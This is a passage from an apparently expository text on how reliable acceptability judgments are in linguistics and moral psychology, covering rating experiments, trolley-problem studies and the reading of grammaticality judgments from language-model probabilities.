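Random samples contain many contrasts that nobody doubts. The 2013 sample, for example, included "Each other like Wallace and Greg", which any English speaker would reject. Such sentences raise the agreement rate but don't show whether the disputed judgments are reliable. For *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages* (2018), Linzen and Oseki, native speakers of Hebrew and Japanese, therefore chose contrasts by hand instead of sampling at random. They picked 14 published contrasts in each language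 that they found questionable, and added four obvious ones. Volunteers, 76 for Hebrew and 98 for Japanese, then rated the sentences from 1 to 7.

Speakers' judgments confirmed all eight obvious contrasts but failed to confirm seven of the 14 doubtful ones in Hebrew and four of the 14 in Japanese. The failures total 11 out of 28, or 39%, although the article's abstract gives the figure as about half. In two of the seven Hebrew failures, speakers significantly preferred the sentence that the original article had marked as bad.

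The 39% estimates how often linguists are right when they doubt a published judgment. It is not an error rate for Hebrew and Japanese linguistics, because Linzen and Oseki tested only judgments they doubted, including just three of the more than one hundred Hebrew examples in one source. The figure supports Culicover and Jackendoff, since if linguists can spot weak judgments by intuition, they can save experiments for those. But this only works if someone who speaks the language checks the judgments, and Linzen and Oseki suspect that bad ones survive more easily in languages that few reviewers speak. The four Japanese contrasts from journals of East Asian linguistics all held up, while the four Japanese contrasts that failed came from books and general journals. This fits their suspicion, but the samples are tiny, and Linzen and Oseki had no set of doubtful English contrasts for comparison.

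Some of the failures may also be due to the experiment's design. Each contrast had only one wording, so an unlucky choice of words could have hidden a real difference. A small sample can hide one too. When Linzen and Oseki reanalyzed the answers of just 20 participants per language, only four of the 14 Hebrew contrasts and seven of the Japanese ones held up.

### Agreement within pairs and across sentences

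Juzek and Häussler (2020), in *Data convergence in syntactic theory and the role of sentence pairs*, argue that tests on sentence pairs are too easy to pass. A pair counts as a success if speakers prefer the right sentence, even if they find both sentences fine or both terrible. Linguists also compare sentences across pairs, for example when they rank some islands as worse than others, and discuss many good sentences that have no bad partner.

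So Juzek and Häussler drew 50 sentences that *Linguistic Inquiry* authors had marked with an asterisk, and separately 50 that the authors had left unmarked. All came from articles that also used intermediate marks such as "?", so an asterisk ought to mean that the sentence is clearly bad. Data from 111 Americans, who rated all 100 on a seven-point scale, went into the analysis. To compare these ratings with the authors' verdicts, Juzek and Häussler counted 1 to 3 as unacceptable and 5 to 7 as acceptable, dropped the 4s, and calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

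$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it was 0.457 in this case. Since half of the sentences had asterisks, chance agreement is about 50%, so this kappa corresponds to agreement on roughly 73% of the ratings. The average ratings of 20 of the 100 sentences fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from the published judgment. For example, "October 1st, he came back" has an asterisk in the original article but averaged 5.74, while the unmarked "There will arrive a man tomorrow" averaged 3.33.

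Juzek and Häussler acknowledge that none of this contradicts the 95%. People can give "October 1st, he came back" a 5.74 and still prefer "He came back October 1st". The 73% also isn't the proportion of correct judgments, because linguists and participants were judging different things. Linguists usually use an asterisk to record a conclusion about grammaticality, which they reach by comparing sentences and reasoning about them, whereas the participants reported acceptability. In addition, no one knows whether the border between grammatical and ungrammatical lies at 4.

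The Hebrew ratings show how far single scores can mislead. Speakers gave one sentence that linguists had marked unacceptable an average of 6.06, reliably below its partner's 6.81. In another pair where the ratings confirmed the expected difference, the acceptable sentence averaged only 4.03. Sorting these two sentences by score would misclassify both, although comparing each with its partner gives the correct result. Juzek and Häussler are right that linguists also make claims that go beyond pairs, but those claims have weaker support than the pairs do.

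### Rating scales and repeat testing

The choice of task could distort the answers. Participants using a Likert scale may see more differences than five or seven points let them express. Magnitude estimation was meant to solve this by letting people use any positive number, but they don't really treat the reference sentence as a unit of measurement, and it isn't clear what "twice as acceptable" would mean. Forced choice avoids numbers, but it provides little information about how large a difference is or how a sentence compares with others outside its pair.

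*Quantifying sentence acceptability measures* (Langsford, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) compared these tasks on 150 pairs from the 2013 sample, with one wording of each. Participants judged a set of sentences, spent a few minutes spotting differences between pictures, and then judged the same sentences again. A separate group judged sentences from the same pool once. This design separates variation within a person from variation between people. Changes in a person's own answers come from inattention or real uncertainty. Any additional disagreement between people comes mostly from differences in their language or in how they use the scale.

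They also tried a less familiar method, in which people choose between two sentences drawn at random from the whole set. A statistical model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone then uses their choices to place each sentence on a common scale, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses.

Langsford and colleagues recorded whether the data for each pair favored one sentence, favored the other or were inconclusive. The table shows how many of the 150 decisions changed on a second test, and how many were inconclusive on the first.

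| Method | Changed, same people | Changed, different people | Inconclusive at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 11 | 17 | 24 |
| Magnitude estimation, adjusted for scale use | 15 | 21 | 35 |
| Magnitude estimation, not adjusted | 18 | 28 | 44 |
| Choice within matched pairs | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| Choice within random pairs | 26 | 27 | 49 |
| Random pairs with Thurstone's model | 12 | 18 | 31 |

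With the full sample, every change was between a clear preference and an inconclusive result. No method favored one sentence on the first test and the other on the second. The differences between methods in how many decisions changed could be due to chance, but the differences in the last column are too large for that. Choice within matched pairs was the most sensitive method. It was also the only one to produce reversals when Langsford and colleagues analyzed smaller groups of participants, so a significant preference from a small forced-choice experiment deserves some suspicion.

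The adjustment for scale use expresses each rating in standard deviations from the participant's own average, as with the island ratings earlier, so that a person who never goes above 5 can be compared with one who never goes below 3. For magnitude estimation, this narrowed the gap between retesting the same people and testing new ones, which suggests that much of the apparent disagreement between speakers came from using numbers differently. The five-point scale did as well as any other method that places all sentences on one scale. But both rounds of judgments took place within about half an hour, so the results don't show whether people would answer the same way a month later.

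### Sentences that fool nearly everyone

A judgment can pass all of these tests and still mislead. Most people accept the sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have" at first and take a while to notice that it makes no sense. It seems to compare two numbers of people, but "than I have" doesn't supply a second number. Linguists call this a comparative illusion. In a 2018 experimental study, Wellwood, Pancheva and colleagues found that people judge such sentences more acceptable when the event can happen repeatedly, as a trip to Russia can. Readers may be reinterpreting the sentence, without noticing, as a claim about how many trips people have made.

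Agreement attraction is another case. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" has a singular subject and a plural verb, but many readers miss the error, and speakers make it too. People also accept the sentence with "is", so they aren't just making the verb agree with the nearest noun. The simplest account is that their rule makes the verb agree with the subject, but a nearby plural sometimes interferes with applying it.

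The most awkward illusion for the method involves clauses nested inside one another. Juzek and Häussler cite an experiment by Christiansen and MacDonald with sentences like these:

- The chef who the waiter who the busboy offended appreciated admired the musicians.
- The chef who the waiter who the busboy offended frequently admired the musicians.

The sentence with "appreciated" is complete: the busboy offended the waiter, the waiter appreciated the chef, and the chef admired the musicians. The sentence with "frequently" is ungrammatical because it has three subjects and only two verbs, yet participants rated it higher than the complete one. Apparently readers lose track of one of the unfinished clauses and don't notice that its verb is missing.

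Comparing two matched sentences fails here, though it solves many other problems. Five people could unanimously choose the ungrammatical sentence, and a larger experiment could confirm their choice. Mahowald and colleagues say that their shortcut doesn't guarantee that a difference is due to syntax.

Calling this an illusion sounds circular, because it assumes that the linguist already knows the rule, but the rule has independent support. Every English speaker requires a verb for each subject in shorter sentences, and readers who go through the long sentence slowly can find the missing verb. People also accept difficult nested sentences more readily in writing than in speech, and the right intonation helps. Neither changes the structure, which suggests that the limit is on processing. The argument is good but not conclusive, and a few linguists hold that the limit on nesting is part of the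 grammar.

Language models seem to share some of these illusions. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg found in 2016 that neural networks, much like people, made more agreement errors when nouns of the other number stood between subject and verb. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) tested comparative illusions and two other kinds. One involves sentences like "The authors that no critics liked have ever won a prize", which many readers accept even though "no" is in the wrong place to license "ever". The other is "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", which people take as sound advice although it literally means the reverse. The models' probabilities resembled human judgments more closely for the illusion with "ever" than for the other two, which depend on working out a meaning, and no model consistently matched people.

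Those models are years older than the current ones, which may be fooled more often or less often. A model that prefers the chef sentence with the missing verb is wrong about the grammar but matches human readers, so a researcher has to decide beforehand whether the test is meant to measure knowledge of grammar or similarity to readers.

### Ratings that change with repetition

Linguists who work on a construction for months often find that the bad examples begin to sound fine. This effect, called satiation, is one reason to distrust experts' judgments. Even Culicover and Jackendoff, who defend informal judgments, concede that overexposure to examples can bias them. In 2000, William Snyder tested satiation experimentally by having people judge several kinds of bad sentence repeatedly. Questions out of a "whether" clause, such as "What do you wonder whether John bought?", became more acceptable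 to them over the session, but violations of the that-trace effect did not.

If that difference is real, satiation might help to sort violations by cause, since processing difficulty could fade with practice while a grammatical ban should not. Jon Sprouse proposed another explanation in 2009. Snyder's questionnaire had more bad sentences than good ones, and people who notice that they keep answering "no" may start to say "yes" to balance their answers. Sprouse did not find the effect in experiments with equal numbers of each. Later experimenters have found it for some islands even with balanced materials, so the balancing of answers probably doesn't fully explain satiation. It is still a good reason to include equal numbers of good and bad sentences, as Linzen and Oseki did, and to check whether early and late answers differ.

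### Graded ratings and graded grammars

Speakers' ratings of sentences form a continuum rather than the two classes of traditional grammars. Mahowald and colleagues found contrasts ranging from enormous to nonexistent, with no gap to mark a border. In Juzek and Häussler's data, the average ratings rose in almost a straight line from the worst sentence to the best. Individual participants also used the middle of the scale freely, so averaging firm but conflicting opinions doesn't explain the line. Langsford and colleagues got much the same result from ratings and from Thurstone's model, which uses only choices between sentences, so the continuum isn't a product of the rating scale either.

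Some linguists conclude that the grammar itself is graded. In Frank Keller's version, each rule has a weight, and a sentence gets worse as the weights of its violations add up. Others keep a grammar in which every sentence is either grammatical or ungrammatical, and attribute intermediate judgments to memory, plausibility and how common the words are. This second view appears to be the majority view in the journal. Juzek and Häussler found no explicit supporters of a graded grammar among the linguists whose sentences they had tested.

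Ratings alone can't show whether grammar is graded or all-or-nothing. In a well-known 1983 experiment, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman asked people how good an example of an odd number various numbers were. Participants rated 3 as a better example than 447, although they knew that a number is either odd or not. Graded ratings are therefore compatible with an all-or-nothing rule, though the experiment doesn't show that grammar follows one.

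The traditional view, that a sentence is either grammatical or not, has more trouble explaining violations that differ in severity for no obvious reason outside the grammar. Linguists generally find "Which topic did you leave because Mary talked about?" worse than "Which topic did John ask who was talking about?" Defenders of the traditional view have to show that the "because" sentence breaks more rules or is harder to process. If they can measure processing difficulty separately and it accounts for the difference, they don't need to give rules different weights. Any remaining difference would favor a graded grammar. So far, the two sides have not agreed on how to subtract the effect of processing difficulty.

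### Forms that speakers use and reject

Both sides in these disputes assume that people report their reactions honestly and that the reactions reflect their own language. The sociolinguist William Labov found exceptions in Philadelphia, where, as in much of the American Midwest, people use "anymore" in positive sentences to mean "nowadays", as in "Gas is expensive anymore". Some of the Philadelphians he studied said that they never used the form, or didn't recognize it as English, and then used it in conversation.

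Labov's earlier work in New York suggests one reason. He played people several pronunciations of a word and asked which was closest to their own. They tended to choose the prestigious one, regardless of how they said the word when they weren't thinking about it. They were reporting the norm they aimed at. Speakers who reject a form may likewise be expressing a rule about respectability, that people shouldn't talk like that. Labov concluded that where usage is more consistent than judgments, a description of the language should follow usage.

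Experimenters try to prevent this with instructions. Linzen and Oseki told participants that a sentence could be acceptable without the approval of official language institutions, as long as it wouldn't sound out of place in a native speaker's conversation. But instructions can't help people who sincerely don't know how they talk, and only recordings of them would reveal the mismatch between their judgments and their speech. Juzek and Häussler left out sentences with colloquial language that might carry a stigma. This made their data cleaner, but it means their agreement figure doesn't cover the sentences on which Labov's speakers were least trustworthy.

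## Inferring moral rules from people's judgments

People judge actions as readily as they judge sentences, and often have as much trouble explaining their judgments. Psychologists have therefore borrowed the method of minimal pairs from linguistics, using short stories instead of sentences.

### Rawls's comparison with grammar

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the philosopher John Rawls compares describing people's sense of justice to describing a native speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical, citing the opening pages of Chomsky's *Aspects* (Rawls, 1999). He writes that people normally acquire a skill in judging things just or unjust, which they can apply to any number of new cases. To describe that skill, a theorist needs principles that, combined with a person's beliefs about the facts, would lead to the same judgments. A list of the judgments is not enough.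 Grammarians had needed theories that went far beyond the rules speakers can recite, and Rawls expected moral theorists to need them too.

Like linguists, Rawls worried about judgments that reflect something other than the underlying skill. He proposed using only "considered judgments", leaving out those that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. His sampling was as informal as any in syntax research. He wrote that, for the purposes of *A Theory of Justice*, only the views of the reader and the author counted.

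### From a pair of cases to a rule

John Mikhail, a philosopher and legal scholar, developed Rawls's remark into a theory of moral grammar, beginning with a doctoral thesis in 2000. According to this theory, someone who hears about an action first works out who did what, what caused what, and which effects the agent was aiming at, then unconsciously applies rules to that structure. One proposed rule is the long-debated principle of double effect, which holds that harming someone for a greater good may be permissible if the harm is a foreseen side effect, but not if it is the means to that good.

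Hauser, Cushman, Mikhail and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, tested this principle on about 5,000 website visitors. The study used variants of the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will kill five people unless someone acts. Denise can turn the train onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Frank can stop it by shoving a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Among participants who saw the relevant case first, 89% said that Denise may turn the train, but only 11% said that Frank may push the man.

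Both actions save five people at the cost of one, so participants weren't just counting deaths. But only Frank uses the man's death as a means, touches him, and creates a new threat instead of redirecting an existing one. A rule about any one of these differences would explain the answers.

The researchers therefore wrote a more closely matched pair of cases. Ned can switch the train onto a side track that loops back to the main track. A heavy man is standing on the loop, and hitting him will slow the train enough for the five to escape. Oscar has the same switch and loop, but a heavy object on the loop will slow the train, and a man happens to be standing in front of it. If nobody were on the loop, Ned's plan would fail but Oscar's would still work, so the man's death is a means of saving the five in Ned's case and a side effect in Oscar's.

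| Candidate rule | Denise and Frank | Oscar and Ned |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number of deaths matters | No difference | No difference |
| Harm by physical contact is worse | Frank is worse | No difference |
| Creating a new threat is worse than redirecting one | Frank is worse | No difference |
| Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect | Frank is worse | Ned is worse |
| **Participants who permitted the action** | **89% and 11%** | **72% and 56%** |

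Only the rule about means and side effects predicts both differences, so that is the rule to infer. Linguists use the same form of argument to infer rules about "that" or "whether".

These figures support a weaker rule than the philosophers' principle, however. Most participants (56%) permitted Ned's action, so they did not treat using a death as forbidden. The gap between Ned and Oscar is also only 16 points, compared with 78 between Denise and Frank, so much of the resistance to pushing probably has another source. Contact and intention may also interact, as distance and structure do in island sentences. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022) reports a test of this in 45 countries. Personal force, such as a push, affected judgments in every cultural cluster. It interacted with intention in Western samples, but the evidence for an interaction was inconclusive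 in Eastern and Southern ones.

The pair may also be flawed, because some participants in the study doubted that a man's body could stop a train. That doubt would give them a reason to reject Ned's plan but not Oscar's, whatever they believed about means and side effects. As with sentences, the remedy is to test the same contrast in several stories.

### Following a principle and stating it

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, did this for three principles. They wrote six pairs of scenarios for each principle, with settings that included trains, boats, burning and a chemical. The 332 people in the analysis rated every scenario from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory), in varying orders. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the average ratings differed significantly in the predicted direction. The remaining pair, which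 tested contact, differed in the same direction but not significantly.

The researchers then showed each participant up to five pairs of scenarios that the participant had judged in line with a principle. Participants saw the two scenarios side by side, with a reminder of which one they had found more permissible, and had to justify the difference in their judgments. The researchers counted an explanation as sufficient if it named a factual difference between the scenarios that could account for the ratings. The percentages below are shares of the 526 usable explanations, not of participants.

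| Principle | Example | Sufficient | Unsure how to justify it | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action is worse than harmful omission | Pulling a lever that drops a man in front of a train, or not pulling one that would stop him from falling | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect | Dropping the man so that his body slows the train, or dropping him as a side effect of redirecting it | 32% | 22% | 17% |
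| Harm by physical contact is worse | Pushing the man, or dropping him with a lever | 60% | 4% | 13% |

Nearly all of the sufficient explanations (95%) named the principle the pair tested. So people could usually state the rule about actions and omissions, but seldom the one about means and side effects, although their ratings followed both. The pairs about means and side effects produced smaller differences in ratings, but this doesn't fully explain the contrast, which remained when the researchers adjusted for it.

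The task made stating a rule unusually easy, because participants had the relevant contrast in front of them. This makes the 32% more striking, but it also limits what we can conclude from the 81%. Someone might notice the difference when asked for a reason and cite it without having used it earlier. Cushman and colleagues accept this, and say that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at establishing it. They define a principle as a factor that consistently changes judgments, whatever the mechanism. They therefore tested whether a rule predicts judgments and whether people can state it, but not whether it causes them. Anyone who asks a model to explain its own judgments faces the same gap between following a rule and stating it.

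Hauser and colleagues got a similar result with Ned and Oscar, though from very few people. To find participants who judged the two cases differently, they contacted people who had seen only one of them and asked about the other, on average 20 weeks later. Of the 68 who judged the cases differently, 45 gave no explanation or added facts to the story. Only three of the remaining 23 gave a sufficient explanation. For Denise and Frank, whose cases differ in more ways, 30% gave a sufficient explanation. The figure was 41% among people who had read moral philosophy and 27% among those who hadn't.

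### Whether morality has a system of its own

Mikhail attributes moral judgments to a system that analyzes actions much as a grammar analyzes sentences, which is a stronger claim than that people follow unstated rules. But Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between action and omission, and between means and side effect, also affect how people represent nonmoral events. Their evidence suggests that the distinctions influence moral judgment through these ordinary representations. If people generally see someone who acts as more of a cause than someone who stands by, a simple rule against causing harm would make harmful actions seem worse than harmful omissions, without a separate moral rule about omissions.

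A defender of moral grammar can reply that any theory has to explain how people work out causes and intentions before they judge an action. This is true even of theories based on emotion, since a listener has to understand what Ned did before feeling anything about it. But it doesn't show that the analysis of causes and intentions belongs to a moral system. If Cushman and Young are correct, the rule about means and side effects can still predict judgments, but it poorly describes what produces them.

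### Whether there is a shared standard

Linguists can describe English because its speakers agree about most sentences. Where two groups consistently disagree, linguists can say the groups speak different dialects and neither is wrong. But people who disagree about Ned usually think the other side is mistaken. When a sample splits 56 to 44, it also isn't obvious whose morality a theory would describe.

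People agree more about contrasts between cases than about single cases. Hauser and colleagues compared judgments of Denise and Frank in 36 groups, defined by traits such as age, religion, education and nationality, and every group was more willing to permit Denise's action. All 16 groups large enough for a comparison of Ned and Oscar were more willing to permit Oscar's. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't limited to one religion or to people with a philosophical education. It is weaker evidence about humanity as a whole, because the participants were English-speaking internet users and about 84% of those who judged Denise or Frank first were American.

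Averages can also hide differences between people. A 16-point gap could arise if everyone were slightly less inclined to permit Ned's action, or if a minority followed the principle strictly and the rest ignored it. Rawls avoided this problem by aiming to describe one educated person's sense of justice. A psychologist could infer each person's rules separately, but each person would then have to judge both cases in many pairs. When participants judged both Ned and Oscar in a single session, only 5.8% judged them differently, presumably because they noticed how similar the stories were and wanted to be consistent.

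### Order and framing

If earlier cases influence later answers, a researcher may be measuring the effect of the questionnaire instead of the person's principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the scenarios affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

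A follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Participants rated actions from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Diverting a train with a switch averaged 3.2 when it came first, but 4.2 when it came after a case in which someone pushes or drops a man in front of the train. The rating for pushing changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. As a result, 24% of participants gave switching and pushing the same rating if they saw the switch first, and 45% did if they saw the push first.

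The order effect was no smaller among philosophers than among the others, even for philosophers who specialized in ethics or reported a stable opinion on the problem. The researchers also told half of the participants to think about other versions of each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed that philosophers are prone to order effects.

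Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between saving some of the people threatened by a disaster and gambling on saving them all. When the options described how many people would be saved, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble. When the same options described how many would die, 79% did. A possible defense of this difference is that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than stated. But that reading should have the same influence wherever the question appears, and the shares choosing the gamble were closer to 50% when the question came second.

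Defenders of moral grammar can treat such order effects as matters of performance, like the memory limits that make nested clauses hard to read. In their support, only 2% of participants rated the switch as worse than the push or the drop, so the order influenced whether people drew a distinction but hardly ever reversed it. But it is hard to know which order distorts the answer. Linguists can check their diagnosis of a confusing nested sentence against shorter sentences with the same structure, but there is no equally clear way to tell whether people who see the push first have lost sight of a principle or have noticed that they don't believe in it.

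For grammar, asking people to choose between matched sentences was the most sensitive way to detect a difference in acceptability, but asking them to compare moral options directly can remove the difference a probe is meant to detect. Bartels (2008) found that when people evaluated both choices together, their approval depended on the total harm and no longer on whether someone did the harm or allowed it. Hauser and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the first answers of different people, which preserves the contrast but yields only group averages. Presenting each case to a language model in a separate conversation removes the effect of order but not the effect of wording.

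### A rule that people follow may be wrong

The rule about physical contact shows why recovering a moral principle from people's judgments does not justify it. Participants' ratings followed the rule, but some participants rejected it once they saw that they had followed it. One wrote of having been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". Philosophers show a similar conflict. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up, participants overall rated pushing a man as worse than dropping him through a trapdoor (5.3 against 4.5). But when asked directly, about 60% of the philosophers said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way makes no moral difference. Of the rest, more said it was better than said it was worse.

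Grammar has no close parallel to this. A linguist who found the that-trace effect pointless would not conclude that English speakers should start saying "Who do you think that saw Mary?" The philosopher Thomas Nagel raised this difference as an objection to Rawls. Ordinary people may agree in condemning something that isn't wrong, whereas whatever native speakers agree on is correct English.

Rawls expected that people who saw an appealing account of their own principles might change their judgments to fit it. He wanted moral theory to match the judgments that remained after people had considered the alternatives, a state he called reflective equilibrium. On this view, an inferred rule is useful in moral argument because people can examine it and then accept or reject it. But a psychologist who wants to predict people's unreflective judgments needs the original rule, including any parts they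 would reject.

Philosophers disagree about how much weight the original judgments deserve. In *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care about Them?*, Allman and Woodward contrast Peter Singer, who distrusts moral intuitions, with Frances Kamm, who thinks a moral theory must largely agree with them. Experiments alone cannot settle this disagreement. They can show that contact influences people's judgments about pushing the man, but an argument for ignoring people's reluctance to push him also requires the premise that contact should not matter, which is a moral claim. Likewise, judgment probes might show that a model treats harmful omissions as less serious than harmful actions, but its developers would still have to decide whether it should.

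## Reading a judgment from a model's probabilities

Psychologists and linguists have to ask people for their judgments. With a language model, a researcher can instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to two strings of words. But a string's probability also depends on its length, how common its words are, and how often people have reason to say such a thing.

### Adding up the words

To score a string, researchers add the logarithms of the model's word-by-word predictions. These logarithms are negative, so a total closer to zero means a more probable string. The numbers below are invented:

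| String | First word | Second word | Third word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | −3 | −7 | −9 | −19 |
| The moon emerge | −3 | −7 | −13 | −23 |
| The moons emerge | −3 | −13 | −8 | −24 |

"The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge" differ only in the last word, so the gap of 4 comes entirely from that word. With natural logarithms, this gap means the grammatical string is about 55 times as probable as the other ($e^4$), which a researcher would count as the model's preference for it.

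Comparing "The moon emerge" with "The moons emerge" gives the wrong answer. This imaginary model has learned something about agreement, since "emerge" is much more probable after "moons" (−8) than after "moon" (−13). But "moons" is so improbable that the ungrammatical string still has the higher total probability. As noted earlier, the real GPT-2 also ranks the ungrammatical string higher.

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the researcher has to decide which ones to count. Pythia models, for example, have no marker for the start of a text, so *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* (Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues, 2024) left the first token of each sentence out of the sum. The choice of model matters too. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used only models that had not been trained to follow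 instructions, because that training changes the probabilities in ways that would have confused the analysis. Chatbots have had this training, so their probabilities are harder to interpret.

### Why the message has to stay the same

Hu and colleagues explain the moon problem with a simple account of where text comes from. A writer has a message in mind, $m$, and puts it into words either according to the grammar ($g = 1$) or with an error ($g = 0$). The probability of a string $s$ is a sum over every message the writer might have had and both ways of expressing it:

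$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

Here $P(m)$ is how often people want to express the message, $P(g \mid m)$ is how often they express it with or without an error, depending on $g$, and $P(s \mid m, g)$ is how often the attempt produces exactly this string.

The account needs some simplifying assumptions. Each message has exactly one grammatical string. (English often allows more than one wording, such as "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents", but Hu and colleagues treat the choice of wording as part of the message.) Errors are rare and occur at about the same rate, $\epsilon$, whatever the message. An error usually produces one of $K$ close neighbors of the intended string.

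Now take a grammatical string $s$ that expresses $m$, and an ungrammatical string $s'$ that differs from it by one error. Nearly all the probability of $s$ comes from people who meant $m$ and expressed it correctly, so $P(s)$ is roughly $P(m)$. Nobody who follows the grammar ever produces $s'$, so all its probability comes from errors, mostly by people who meant $m$. That makes $P(s')$ roughly $P(m) \times \epsilon / K$. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives:

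$$\log P(s) - \log P(s') \approx \log K - \log \epsilon$$

The probability of the message cancels out. Since $\epsilon$ is a small fraction, its logarithm is negative and the difference is positive, so the grammatical string should have the higher probability however odd the message is. If the two strings express different messages, their $\log P(m)$ terms don't cancel, and the difference between those terms can be large enough to reverse the result.

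For example, suppose that one sentence in 1,000 contains an error and that errors take ten equally common forms, so any particular error turns up once in 10,000 sentences. Suppose also that people write about the moon emerging 100,000 times as often as they write about several moons emerging. For every "The moons emerge", a collection of text will then contain about 100,000 examples of "The moon emerges" and ten of "The moon emerge". A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would rank the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" above the grammatical "The moons emerge". It would also rank "The moon emerges" far above both, and comparing that sentence with "The moon emerge" reveals the grammar.

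Hu and colleagues build their example from eight strings, by combining "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical. The other five are each one change away from at least one of those three:

| Ungrammatical string | Grammatical strings one change away |
|---|---|
| The moon emerge | The moon emerges; The moons emerge |
| The moons emerges | The moon emerges; The moons emerge |
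| A moon emerge | A moon emerges |
| A moons emerges | A moon emerges |
| A moons emerge | The moons emerge |

GPT-2's surprisal was lower on average for the three grammatical strings than for the other five, but it also tended to be lower for strings with "moon" than for strings with "moons".

Hu and colleagues count seven minimal pairs here, one for each grammatical string in the right-hand column, which seems too many. Their definition also requires the ungrammatical string to be almost certainly an attempt at its partner's message, and "The moon emerge" can't be almost certainly an attempt at two different messages. People talk about one moon far more than about several, so its proper partner is "The moon emerges". To make a fair pair, a researcher therefore has to consider what the writer of the ungrammatical string most likely meant, not just change a single word.

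The assumption about error rates can also fail. Hu and colleagues note that people may make more errors when a message requires clauses nested three deep. The expected gap between the good and bad versions of such a sentence is then smaller, even if the bad version is just as ungrammatical as it would be in a simpler sentence.

### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from this account and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B for English, and two models trained on Chinese text for Chinese. All four are much less capable than the current leading models.

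The account predicts that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should rise and fall together, because both depend partly on how common the message is. An ungrammatical sentence with a common message should be more probable than one with a rare message, whereas if probability depended on grammaticality alone, every ungrammatical sentence would have a probability near zero. In BLiMP and four other collections of pairs, the two probabilities were strongly correlated. Hu and colleagues used a separate language model to estimate how much the two sentences differed in meaning, and the correlation was generally weaker when the difference was larger. These results support the account less than they seem to, because two sentences that share all but one word would have similar probabilities even in a model that only counted words.

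The prediction about human ratings is more demanding. When both sentences in a pair carry the same message, its plausibility should cancel out of people's ratings as well as the model's probabilities. Pairs with a large gap in probability should then also have a large gap in ratings. To test this, Hu and colleagues took 1,883 English pairs from the two samples of *Linguistic Inquiry* sentences and 213 Chinese pairs based on a syntax textbook. They dropped the quarter of the pairs that differed most in wording. One dropped pair was "The apples fell just a short fall to the lower deck" (and a further clause) and "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence", which don't carry the same message. In the remaining pairs, the gaps in probability and ratings were correlated in both languages.

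That correlation should also weaken when the sentences in a pair are less similar in meaning. It did in English, but Hu and colleagues found no clear evidence of this in Chinese. They suggest that the Chinese pairs may have varied too little in similarity, that the model estimating similarity may have been worse in Chinese, or that Chinese speakers' ratings may reflect somewhat different things. The Chinese sample was also small. Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs into ten groups by similarity, so each group had at most about 21 Chinese pairs, and a correlation based on so few is very imprecise.

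Finally, the account predicts that probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they don't come in pairs, because their messages can differ in any way. Hu and colleagues measured the separation by the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of grammatical sentences that score above a cutoff against the share of ungrammatical ones that do, as the cutoff varies. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means that some cutoff separates the sentences perfectly, and 0.5 means that the scores rank them no better than chance.

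Suppose one pair of sentences has log probabilities of −20 (grammatical) and −30 (ungrammatical), and another pair has −45 and −50. The grammatical sentence has the higher probability in both pairs, so accuracy on pairs is 100%. But the AUC compares every grammatical sentence with every ungrammatical one, which makes four comparisons. The grammatical sentence has the lower probability in one of them (−45 against −30), so the AUC is 0.75.

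On real sentences from five English collections, the AUC never exceeded 0.75 for either model, even after several corrections for length and word frequency. On minimal pairs, the models preferred the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time. These results fit the account but are weak evidence for it, because it predicted only that separation might be poor, and almost any result would fit that. The account is more useful for showing that a low AUC is not good evidence that a model lacks grammatical knowledge.

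### Correcting for length and word frequency

Adding a word to a string usually lowers its probability, which makes it harder to test for the that-trace effect. If a model gives "Who do you think that saw Mary?" a lower probability than "Who do you think saw Mary?", the extra word might be the whole reason. In a factorial design, the researcher also measures how much adding "that" lowers the probability of "Who do you think Mary saw?", where English allows it, and subtracts this drop from the first. If "that" lowers the probability more in the question about the subject, sentence length can't explain the difference.

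Researchers who want to score single sentences need a formula instead. The best known is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

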